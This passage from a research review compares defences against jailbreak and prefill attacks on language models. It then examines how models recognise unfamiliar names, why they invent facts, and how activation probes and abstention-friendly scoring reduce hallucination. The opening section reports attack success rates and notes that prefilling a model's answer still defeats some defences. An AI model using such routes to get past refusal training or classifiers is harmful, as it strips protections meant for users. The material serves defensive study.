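Ordinary users can't ablate activations, so the results on prompt attacks matter more. The next table averages results from six attacks on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The last two columns show how often the models answered safe requests that sound dangerous and how often they answered everyday requests.

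| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Safe but suspicious requests answered | Everyday requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 92.4% | 98.4% |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 79.6% | 97.5% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% | 94.2% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 61.2% | 94.0% |
| Adversarial changes to the input's numbers | 4.5% | 46.4% | 94.7% |
| Recovery examples | 11.1% | 58.8% | 96.8% |

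DeepRefusal also uses the refusal direction, ablating it at random layers and tokens during training. Latent adversarial training searches for any change in activations that would produce a harmful answer, then trains the model to resist it, so it doesn't require identifying a refusal direction.

Fail-closed training had the lowest average attack success rate, but its lead over latent adversarial training was small enough to be due to chance. Its clearer advantage was that it caused less over-refusal. It still made some models refuse more harmless requests that sound suspicious. Llama 2 7B answered 46% of them after training, down from 72%, and Gemma 2 9B answered 76%, down from 100%. Qwen2.5 14B showed no drop.

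Two choices may have helped the fail-closed method in this comparison. Its training data included 200 requests from the same collection as the 50 suspicious-sounding test requests, though the two sets did not overlap. The researchers also chose which training round to keep by trying five of the six attacks on other harmful requests. On a newer model, Granite 4.1 8B, 0.7% of attacks succeeded against DeepRefusal, compared with 1.9% against the fail-closed model. But DeepRefusal answered only 38% of the suspicious-sounding requests, while the fail-closed model answered all of them.

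Fail-closed training was weakest when an attacker could write the beginning of the model's answer, which some systems allow. It reduced the average success rate of these attacks from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the rate for Llama 3 8B remained between 83.5% and 87.5%. A model can apparently have several ways to refuse and still continue a harmful answer that someone else has started. Coalson and Hong tested only models that don't write out their reasoning before answering, so they don't know how well the method would work on models that do.

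### Safety data and classifiers

Ordinary safety data often teaches a model little beyond the first few words of a refusal, such as "I cannot". Training on recovery examples is a sensible fix, and it doesn't use the refusal direction. Each example begins with the first part of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal, so the model learns to stop even after a bad start.

Recovery examples usually worked better than their average attack success rate of 11.1% in the table suggests. Most of the failures came from Gemma 2 9B, where 39.6% of attacks still succeeded. In the two Llama models the rate was 2.2%, compared with 1.0% and 0.5% for fail-closed training. The refusal direction did help explain the failure in Gemma. One attack that succeeded 82% of the time had suppressed the refusal signal by 96.4%. When the researchers restored the signal, the success rate fell to 0%, but adding a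 random direction of the same size left it at 80%.

Developers can also use separate classifiers instead of relying on the model to refuse. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in January 2025, check prompts and the model's answers. The company trained them on synthetic examples based on written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In its automated tests, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%. These figures are not comparable with those for fail-closed training because the models and attacks were different.

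The 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, combines linear probes on the model's activations with external classifiers. A first check that uses little compute sends only suspicious conversations to a second check that uses more. Anthropic reported that the system refused 0.05% of real traffic. The system is good evidence that reading activations can reduce the compute a practical defence needs, but its probes don't depend on the refusal direction, because they learn to detect harmful conversations from labelled examples.

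A classifier protects a model only while the developer controls how people use it. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the classifier, so defences built into the weights matter more for open models.

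## How does recognition of names explain some hallucinations?

Chat models also refuse some questions because they don't know the answer. A model asked where an obscure basketball player was born may reply that it doesn't have that information, or it may make up a city. *Head-to-Tail* had found both responses to questions about obscure subjects. Ferrando and colleagues looked inside models for a signal that could determine which response a model gives.

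### Sorting names by what a model knows

They studied two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They took nearly 35,000 names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, along with facts about each. They then had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A name counted as known to that model if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the names in between. The labels are rough, because a model can guess a city's country correctly without knowing anything about the city.

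Next, they ran sparse autoencoders on the model's activations at the last token of each name, where the model has read the whole name. They gave every latent a score:

separation score = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

A latent that is active on 70% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.65. The team reversed the subtraction to find latents for unknown names. To avoid latents that worked only for films or only for cities, they took each latent's lowest score across the four types and chose the latent with the highest such score. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best latents were in the middle layers.

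In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent activates on "Michael Jordan" and the unknown-entity latent activates on "Michael Joordan". The same two latents also distinguish *12 Angry Men* from "20 Angry Men", and the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine" from "Turquoise Submarine".

To check this on new data, the team ran the models on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity latent was active on 76% of the titles in Llama, 55% in the larger Gemma and 53% in the smaller one. The known-entity latent was active on about 13%, 22% and 6%, respectively. The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but the unknown-entity latent missed nearly half the songs in the Gemma models. Some of the titles may also match text in the training data.

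The team found almost no relationship between the latents' activity and how predictable each token is in ordinary web text, with correlations of at most 0.07. They tested this because the last word of a famous title is easy to guess, so the latents might have been tracking predictability instead of recognition.

### Making a chat model decline or invent

To test whether the latents affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues turned the sentences into questions and asked the chat version of each model 100 of them about unknown names. They steered at the last token of the name and at the template tokens after the question. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown-entity latent's direction made the model decline almost every question, and also one about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction had a smaller effect on the refusal rate, but it could still make the model invent an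 answer. For example, the steered model made up an answer to a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, which the model had declined without steering.

The team also edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction. Refusals then fell sharply, which suggests that the model relies on that direction to refuse. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama. In Llama, steering with the known-entity latent did not reduce refusals.

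The autoencoders were trained on the base models, which have no training in when to decline a question, so it is a little surprising that their latents control refusals in the chat models. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a model learns to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones during pre-training, and that chat training then attaches a new response to that signal. Google did train Gemma 2's chat version on examples that encouraged refusals to reduce hallucination. The explanation resembles the one for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning uses characters the model already represents. The steering results fit this explanation, but nobody observed the connection forming during training.

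### What happens to the stored facts

Recognition also affects how the model retrieves facts. Earlier research found that retrieval usually happens in two steps. Attention heads in the early layers gather the parts of a name at its last token. Heads in later layers then extract facts from that token and move them to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. When Gemma 2 2B was given the name of the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these later heads promoted "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and another promoted "NBA".

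These heads paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones. When the team added the unknown-entity direction at a known name, attention to the name fell. When they added the known-entity direction at an unknown name, it rose. They compared these changes with the effects of ten random latents:

| Model | Known-entity latent raised attention more than | Unknown-entity latent lowered attention more than |
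|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 random latents | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best unknown-entity latent did better, beating nine of the ten. When a name is unfamiliar, the signal may therefore both make a refusal more likely and weaken the model's search for facts it probably doesn't have.

### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

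In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced more of the steps between a name and a refusal. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. They built a replacement model that used 30 million features in place of the neurons of the MLPs. For a single prompt, they could then graph which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the answer. Because the replacement is only approximate, they treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the features in the real model.

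One of their questions was which sport Michael Batkin plays. When Haiku simply continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it chose pickleball, a sensible guess for a program that predicts text. When a user asked the question in a chat, Haiku apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. According to the graph, the refusal came about like this:

1. The chat format alone activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model is inclined to decline any question.
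2. The tokens of the name activate "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. Features related to sport push towards naming a sport, but more weakly.
4. Nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, so the model declines.

The first step is the same for Michael Jordan, but his name also activates features specific to him. These activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The push towards naming a sport is then stronger, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

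On this account, the model declines to answer by default, and recognising a name switches that default off, so the model doesn't have to notice that a fact is missing in order to decline. This fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features that were active for Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and co-author of the study, Haiku declined, and none of those features were active.

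| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | "Known answer" strengthened | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Known answer" weakened | Sometimes gives words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Unfamiliar name" strengthened | Does not decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | "Known answer" strengthened | Invents an answer |
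| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | "Known answer" greatly weakened | Eventually declines |

The third result did not fit the graph, which implied that strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features would produce a refusal. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' usual activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism. They report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. We therefore know that some of Haiku's hallucinations arise this way, but we don't know what proportion do.

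Models make more mistakes about rarer subjects as a rule, but the circuit suggests that a chat model is most likely to make up facts about moderately well-known people. Their names are familiar enough to switch off the refusal, but the model knows little about them. The circuit could also explain why GPT-4 hallucinated less about the most obscure subjects in *Head-to-Tail*.

### Does the model rely on these latents?

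Both studies needed strong interventions, and steering a model strongly along a direction may affect it in ways that the signal's normal variation never does. In October 2026, Che and Li tested this in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* with the two latents from Gemma 2 2B. They first repeated the original steering on 400 questions about unknown names, and the share that the model declined rose from 33% to 79%. On another 400 questions, they set the unknown-entity latent to chosen values only at the last token of the name.

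| Value of the unknown-entity latent | Change in questions declined |
|---|---|
| As high as the original steering pushed it, above any natural value | +12.0 points |
| Near the top of its natural range | +1.5 points |

The second change was small enough to be due to chance. Che and Li then paired 148 questions about unknown names with similar questions about known ones. The model declined 41 more of the questions about unknown names. Copying the unknown-entity latent's value from each unknown name to its known partner produced only 12% of that difference, or about five refusals. Doing the same with the known-entity latent produced 5%. The test can detect a real effect, because setting a refusal direction like Arditi's to its natural value raised refusals of instructions by 29 points.

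They also used names that have a common and a rare form, such as the game Battlefield Play4Free, also called BFP4F. Accuracy was 11.2 points higher on questions that used the common form. Copying the whole activation from the common name to the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the known-entity latent's value didn't raise it. The activation at the name therefore carries what the model needs to recall the fact, but this latent accounts for almost none of it.

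This is a serious problem for the claim that the two latents are the mechanism, but less so for the idea of entity recognition. Che and Li found larger effects with a direction they obtained by subtracting average activations, without an autoencoder. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the direction's value from unknown to known names reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals, but copying it the other way removed only 7%. In Gemma the figures were 27% and 61%. The mismatch may arise because several parts of the model carry the same information, so changing one can be enough to cause a refusal, while removing it leaves the others in place. All these edits were made at a single token, so they could miss what happens at other tokens.

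Other results suggest that recognising an unfamiliar name and deciding to decline are separate steps. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe told the two apart perfectly from layer 5 onwards, though many of the invented names sound made up, which makes them easier to detect. The difference between the two groups' average activations also gave a direction that separated them perfectly, but steering along it made the model decline less often. Vicentino found a similar entity-recognition latent in Qwen3.6-27B (*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*), but steering with it did not improve the model's choice of when to decline.

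### Errors about names the model knows

Ferrando and colleagues present their account as covering only one important subset of hallucinations, those in which a prompt asks for information the model does not have. It explains little about mistakes in reasoning or misreadings of a document in the prompt, because neither error depends on whether a name is familiar. If the model learned something false about a famous person from its training data, recognising the name would make the false answer more likely by suppressing the refusal.

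A model can also give wrong answers about a person it has learned a lot about. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama, whose name appears so often with Chicago that a model may give the city as his birthplace. They asked Llama 3 8B for 12,293 facts and then blocked the flow of information from the subject of each question (the person or thing it was about) to the end of the prompt. They classed a wrong answer as "associated", meaning that the model had drawn on something it had learned about the subject, if the blocking changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers, and classed the other wrong answers as "unassociated".

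By this measure, 1,406 of the 8,787 errors (16%) were associated, and the share was 29% for the most popular subjects. In associated errors, the activations at the subject's name were about as large as in correct answers, and disturbing them had a similar effect on the answer. Unassociated errors relied less on the name, as we would expect from entity recognition. The 16% is probably an underestimate, because the cut-off was the average for correct answers, and many correct answers must fall below that average too.

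Knowing that an error draws on stored associations doesn't explain why the model uses the wrong one. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, studied this from behaviour alone. They gave models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families a description that fitted two similar scientists except for one decisive fact, and asked which scientist it described. In one version of the test, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Models made many of the errors despite correctly answering separate questions about the relevant facts.

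In September 2026, Tong, Bai and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, developed the explanation further in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. In one example, they ask a model whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the act All-Stars. The second clue rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him, possibly because the record label, which fits both men, is more strongly connected with Clapton in the training data.

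They treat the choice as a contest between two "keys", each of which retrieves one answer. Under some simplifying assumptions, the odds are

P(right answer) / P(wrong answer) ∝ (prior strength of right key / prior strength of wrong key) × (fit of question to right key / fit of question to wrong key)

Suppose the wrong key was three times as common in training as the right key, but the question fits the right key twice as well. If the odds of a right answer equal the product of these two ratios, they are ⅓ × 2 = ⅔, so the model answers correctly only 40% of the time, even though it has the necessary knowledge.

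The team tested the first factor by further training three models on text about invented people. The people came in pairs who shared four facts and differed in one, and the team varied how often the text linked one of the shared facts to each person. As the imbalance grew, the models increasingly favored the person whom the text linked to that fact more often. The team's measure of this preference rose from 0.03 to 0.23 in Qwen2.5, from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral 3, and from almost zero to 0.06 in Llama 3.2. This is good causal evidence that frequency in training can bias a choice between two familiar people.

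For real scientists, the researchers replaced the input numbers for keywords in the question, such as an award or a university, with an average. This changed the model's preference substantially, and by similar amounts whether the original answer was right (0.50) or wrong (0.45). A strong link between a word and a person is therefore not in itself a sign of error. Keywords pushed towards opposite answers in 19.3% of pairs in questions the model got wrong, compared with 13.7% in those it got right.

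In these experiments, the team changed the input or the training data and measured answer probabilities. They did not locate a key inside a model, so the evidence is closer to black-box testing than to the work on latents. Both accounts can apply to the same mistake. Clapton and Stewart are both familiar names, so a circuit like Haiku's would suppress the refusal, and the stronger association would then determine which name the model gives.

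Tong and colleagues also sorted errors from several tests into four kinds, which together account for 95 to 99% of the errors in the three tests below.

| Kind of error | Choosing between scientists | General trivia | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | 43.0% | 37.4% | 21.0% |
| The model has learned something false | 5.4% | 47.6% | 7.2% |
| A competing association wins | 34.7% | 11.2% | 47.1% |
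| The answer changes between attempts | 15.3% | 2.4% | 20.0% |

The sorting rules differed between tests, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Entity recognition mainly concerns the first row, and only the cases there that involve an unfamiliar name. Competing associations seem to explain the maths errors less well than the 47.1% suggests, because blanking out single phrases was a weaker guide to mistakes there. A wrong result in a long calculation can come from many small steps instead of one misleading word. In the trivia test, the largest group of errors came from falsehoods the model had learned, which neither account explains.

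## Did entity recognition help detect or reduce hallucinations?

If a model's activations differ between familiar and unfamiliar names, a program that reads them might warn people about invented facts. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents probes that read activations during long answers and flag false names, dates and citations as the model writes them. Three members of the team had also worked on the entity-recognition study, so the paper is a natural place to look for that study's practical benefits.

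### Teaching a probe to spot invented details

To train the probes, the team needed long answers with every false detail marked. They compiled more than 20,000 prompts on general subjects, famous people, academic references and court cases, and asked models to answer with as many specifics as possible. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the names, dates and citations in each answer, searched the web and labelled each item as supported or unsupported. If Claude found too little evidence to decide, the team counted the item as a hallucination.

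The labels contain mistakes. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the team planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia, Claude found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

The simplest probe reads the activation h at each token, in a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

The probe learns the numbers w and b, and σ converts the result to p, the estimated probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated item. An item's score is the highest p among its tokens, because the error may be in only part of the item, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002". A second version of the probe also trains small LoRA matrices inside the model, which improves detection but can change what the model writes.

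### Comparison with semantic entropy

Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with measures that use only a model's outputs. The best known is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers disagree when it answers the same question several times. One groups the answers by meaning, takes each group's share of the probability (p₁, p₂ and so on) and computes

semantic entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

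An example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows why this can work. DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Each date makes up one-third of the answers, so their entropy is log 3, or about 1.1. Three identical answers would have an entropy of 0.

The table shows how well each method separated false items from true ones in Llama 3.3 70B's answers. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Token entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are.

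| Test | Semantic entropy | Token entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths problems | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' advantage was largest on long answers, which mix many true and false details. On short trivia answers from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy scored 0.94 and the linear probe scored 0.92. Probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, so the expensive labels for long answers were worth having.

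Even the best probe is too unreliable to use without supervision. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of the true items in long factual answers, it caught 72% of the false ones, compared with 39% for semantic entropy.

A stronger behavioural baseline is to look up every detail with a search engine, as Claude did to produce the labels. The probe is trained to predict those labels, so this test could not show that it is more accurate than that baseline. But the probe works while the model is writing and adds almost no computation.

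### What the probes owed to entity recognition

The probing method depends very little on the entity latents. Ferrando and colleagues found those latents in the middle layers, at the last token of a name in the user's question. The probes are trained on labels and read activations near the final layer, at tokens the model writes. They also detect wrong answers to maths problems, which contain no unfamiliar names. Obeso and colleagues concentrated on names and dates mainly because their clear boundaries in a text make it possible to label single tokens.

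The method relies only on the more general fact that activations carry information about whether an answer is correct. Researchers knew this before anyone described the entity latents, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites evidence for it from 2022. The entity latent study may have encouraged the team to try the method, but they could have built the same probes without it.

The probes also work on text from other models. A probe on one model usually scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's answers than on its own model's answers. The probe may be detecting whether the text fits what its own model has learned. It cannot have been detecting whether the other model had stored the fact, since it had no access to that model's activations. Outsiders could therefore check a private model's answers by running them through an open model with a probe.

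Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, made more use of sparse autoencoders. They took questions where they knew both the right answer and a wrong one, and scored each latent in Gemma 2 9B by how far it pushed the model towards the wrong one:

score = z × d·(u_wrong − u_right)

Here z is the latent's strength, d is its direction, and each u is the direction that makes the model more likely to write one of the two answers. A probe trained on the 100 highest-scoring latents out of 131,072 detected hallucinations better than the existing methods the researchers tried. But the researchers selected latents for their effect on the answer and didn't check whether any responded to unfamiliar names.

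### Some questions invite invention more than others

Entity recognition may explain why a model declines a question about an unfamiliar name, but not why the same model declines one such question and invents an answer to another. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposed that the difference depends on how the model represents the relation in the question, such as the link between a landmark and its country.

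For some relations, a single rule takes the model from almost any subject to its answer:

o ≈ Ws + b

A relation such as a landmark's country might follow a linear rule, o = Ws + b, where s is the activation for the subject and o is the activation for the answer. The matrix W and the constant b are the same for every subject, so the model could apply the rule to a landmark that doesn't exist and still produce a plausible country. If a relation follows no such rule, the model would have to rely more on facts stored about each subject, and it might decline more readily when it has none.

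Lu and colleagues fitted the rule to three-quarters of a set of real pairs. On the rest, they used cosine similarity to measure how much closer the rule brought the subject's activation to the answer's. The improvement was 0.94 for a landmark's country but only 0.62 for a company's chief executive. They then tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on invented names, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. One model said the invented "Tedoso Hall" was in the United States.

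All four models invented answers more often for relations that were more linear, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. When the models were pooled, the correlation was 0.67 to 0.70 after controlling for question length or for how real the name seemed. Two larger Mistral models showed the same pattern.

This comes closer to predictive power than the probes do, because the team used a hypothesis about internal structure to predict how unedited models would treat names outside the data used for the rule. But the correlation of 0.58 comes from only 15 relations, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.1 to 0.84. Nobody has changed a relation's linearity to see whether hallucinations change too.

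A tester might also have guessed much of the pattern from the questions. There are fewer than 200 countries, and some are much more common answers than others, so a model can easily produce a likely one, whereas a chief executive could have almost any name. The team's checks suggest that linearity adds some information beyond simple measures of how concentrated the answers are, but the team could not fully separate the two explanations.

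Linearity would also be a poor reason to make a model decline a question. The models answered questions about real subjects more accurately when the relation was more linear, so declining all questions about those relations would remove many correct answers.

### Are there errors that only internal signals catch?

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods of detecting or correcting hallucinations in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They first sorted the models' wrong answers by asking each question again with up to 30 rewordings, several instructions and different sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a "semantic illusion". If the model was wrong every time and never expressed doubt, they called it a "confabulation". In the remaining cases, the model never gave the right answer but expressed uncertainty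 at least once.

| Source of the signal | Where it did best |
|---|---|
| What the model writes about its own confidence | Detecting expressed uncertainty |
| Agreement between repeated answers | Correcting semantic illusions |
| Activations and other internal states | Detecting and correcting confabulations |

This pattern is reasonable because a confidently written falsehood contains no words of doubt for an outside method to detect. Confabulations are also the errors most like those entity recognition is meant to explain, since the model probably lacks the fact or can't retrieve it. However, the study does not show that any error can be detected only with internal signals. The other signals also detected some confabulations, and Kim and colleagues say "only" just about correction, where internal signals were the only kind of uncertainty signal with a meaningful effect. Methods that supplied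 outside information corrected more, at about 20%.

The original instructions asked only for an answer, and 36% of the errors were confabulations. When the team added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% of errors and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. This change overstates how often the model would decline in practice, because a single admission of doubt among all the versions was enough to take an error out of the confabulation group. Methods based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining confabulations, up from about a third under the original instructions.

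### Steering a model to decline

The most direct way to reduce hallucinations with entity recognition would be to strengthen the unknown-entity latent. But the steering experiments on Gemma showed that this may also make the model decline questions it could have answered, unless a separate method determines when to steer.

A small hackathon team tried the approach on medical questions with Llama 3.1 8B. They found no latent that responded almost exclusively to diseases the model knew nothing about, although the split had been clear for films and basketball players. Their best result came from steering on a latent labelled as medical imaging. At one strength, this cut the hallucination rate by about 6% from a baseline of 26%, but weaker steering raised it to as much as 75%. A latent about not recommending medical interventions looked more relevant, but steering on it seemed only to increase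 hallucinations.

The improvement is too small and inconsistent to be good evidence of a real effect. A team that tries several latents and strengths is likely to find a combination that helps a little by chance, and nothing about medical imaging explains why that latent should make answers more accurate.

Obeso and colleagues tried a more selective remedy, stopping an answer and replacing it with "I don't know" when a probe's score passed a threshold. They tested it on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, which the team considers impractical for ordinary use.

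### Internal signals as rewards

Training can change a model's answers permanently, but someone has to judge which answers deserve a reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes as the judges. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and tested the method on Gemma 3 12B:

1. One probe finds each checkable claim in Gemma's answer, and another estimates whether it is false.
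2. If the estimate is high enough, the system asks Gemma in a separate conversation to keep, withdraw or correct the claim.
3. Further probes estimate whether a withdrawal or correction resolved the error. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the reply.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards Gemma according to this estimate, multiplied by scores for clarity and relevance.

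The probes read a frozen copy because the model in training could otherwise earn rewards by changing its activations instead of its answers. As with the earlier probes, the labels came from a larger model with web search, in this case Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team estimated that using Gemini itself to grade the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, while the probes cost about $3,800.

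The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma, but the trained model alone accounted for only 10 percentage points of this reduction. Another 13 points came from corrections that resolved false claims, and 35 came from inserting the corrections while Gemma was still writing the answer, which made the later text more accurate. To get these results, the system wrote 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to choose between them.

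The same monitoring and inserted corrections cut the original Gemma's hallucinations by roughly 31% without reward training, so much of the benefit came from catching errors during writing. The monitor still missed 44% of hallucinations, and about 15% of the claims it flagged were not false.

Prasad and colleagues checked whether the model had simply become more cautious. On its own, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. With inserted corrections, the number fell about 7%, to 59.1. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, while most other scores hardly changed. In rare cases, repeated corrections made an answer break down. The team used the same Gemini procedure to label the training data and grade the results, so any systematic mistakes in it would make the method look better than it is, though they also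 audited the grades by hand.

They also compared the probe with Gemma's own ratings of its proposed corrections, on a scale from 1 to 10. With 256 versions to choose from, selecting by probe gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher than selecting by rating. Gemma's activations therefore held information about its corrections that its ratings lacked. But this information came from probes trained on labels, as it did for Obeso's team, and not from the entity latents.

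### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains the problem without looking inside a model at all. Suppose we use a language model to judge whether statements are true. We give it a mixture of half true statements and half plausible falsehoods, and count a statement as "true" when the model assigns it a probability above a certain level. The paper proves that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − (true statements / false statements) − δ

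The last term, δ, measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and is normally small after pre-training. Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of right to wrong dates is about 0.003. If a well-calibrated model misjudged 10% of the mixture, at least 19.7% of the birthdays it wrote would be wrong.

For facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, one can predict a minimum hallucination rate from the training data alone. If 20% of people's birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pre-trained should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. This gives a mathematical basis for the known link between how rare a fact is and how often models get it wrong.

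Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. They award one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing always beats admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer cost one point instead, a model with probability p of being right would expect

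p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

points from answering, so it should answer only if p is above 50%. The paper wants the main tests to stop penalising uncertainty, because a few extra hallucination tests can't outweigh them.

This account is compatible with entity recognition, because a model can have a good signal that a name is unfamiliar and still learn to answer if training rewards answering. The account also suggests a remedy that doesn't require access to that signal.

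In OpenAI's post about *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the model that declined more SimpleQA questions got far fewer wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1% of questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. These are different models, so changes other than training to abstain may have contributed. Even so, the newer model gave only about 8% fewer correct answers than the older one, whereas Llama lost half of its correct answers on the same test when a probe stopped it from answering some questions.

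| Remedy | Reduction in errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on a medical latent | About 6% at the best strength | Large increase in errors at other strengths |
| Stopping an answer when a probe fires | Varies with the threshold | About half of correct answers for a meaningful reduction |
| Training with probe rewards, model alone | 10% | Two points on MMLU |
| The same, with monitoring and inserted corrections | 58% | About 7% fewer checkable claims |
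| A newer model that declines more often | 65% | About 8% of correct answers |
| Supplying outside information | About 20% of confabulations corrected | Extra searches, including for errors that don't need them |

The figures come from different models and tests, so the table can't be used to rank the remedies, but it shows that the behavioural ones are hard to improve on. Internal signals might work best combined with them, for example by deciding when a search is worthwhile. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, the methods that used outside information flagged all three kinds of error at similar rates, although rewording the question would have fixed some of the errors. A combined system would have to do better than the simple behavioural rule that *When Not to Trust Language Models* proposed in 2022, which is to look up only obscure subjects.

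### The latest hallucination rates

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, already scores models roughly as the statistical account recommends. Its AA-Omniscience test adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score of 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The rise is not due to easier questions, because the new version removed those that models had largely mastered.

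The test's hallucination rate is the share of questions answered wrongly among those the model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. A low rate doesn't mean a model knows more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, Fable 5.1 got about 22% of all questions wrong, and its hallucination rate was about 70%. On the same assumption, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% wrongly.

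Developers' own hallucination figures can be unstable. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% later the same day. It also lowered the older GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users. The changes increased the implied reduction in hallucination rate from Sol to Astra from 66% to 79%.

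OpenAI has said little about what caused the gains in factuality. In *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, it says that it trained these two smaller models with methods similar to Astra's, and that this gave them Astra's advances in factuality. This description is too general to show whether the gains came from teaching the models to decline to answer, from better data or from signals inside the model.

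## Can internal methods find problems that nobody has yet observed?

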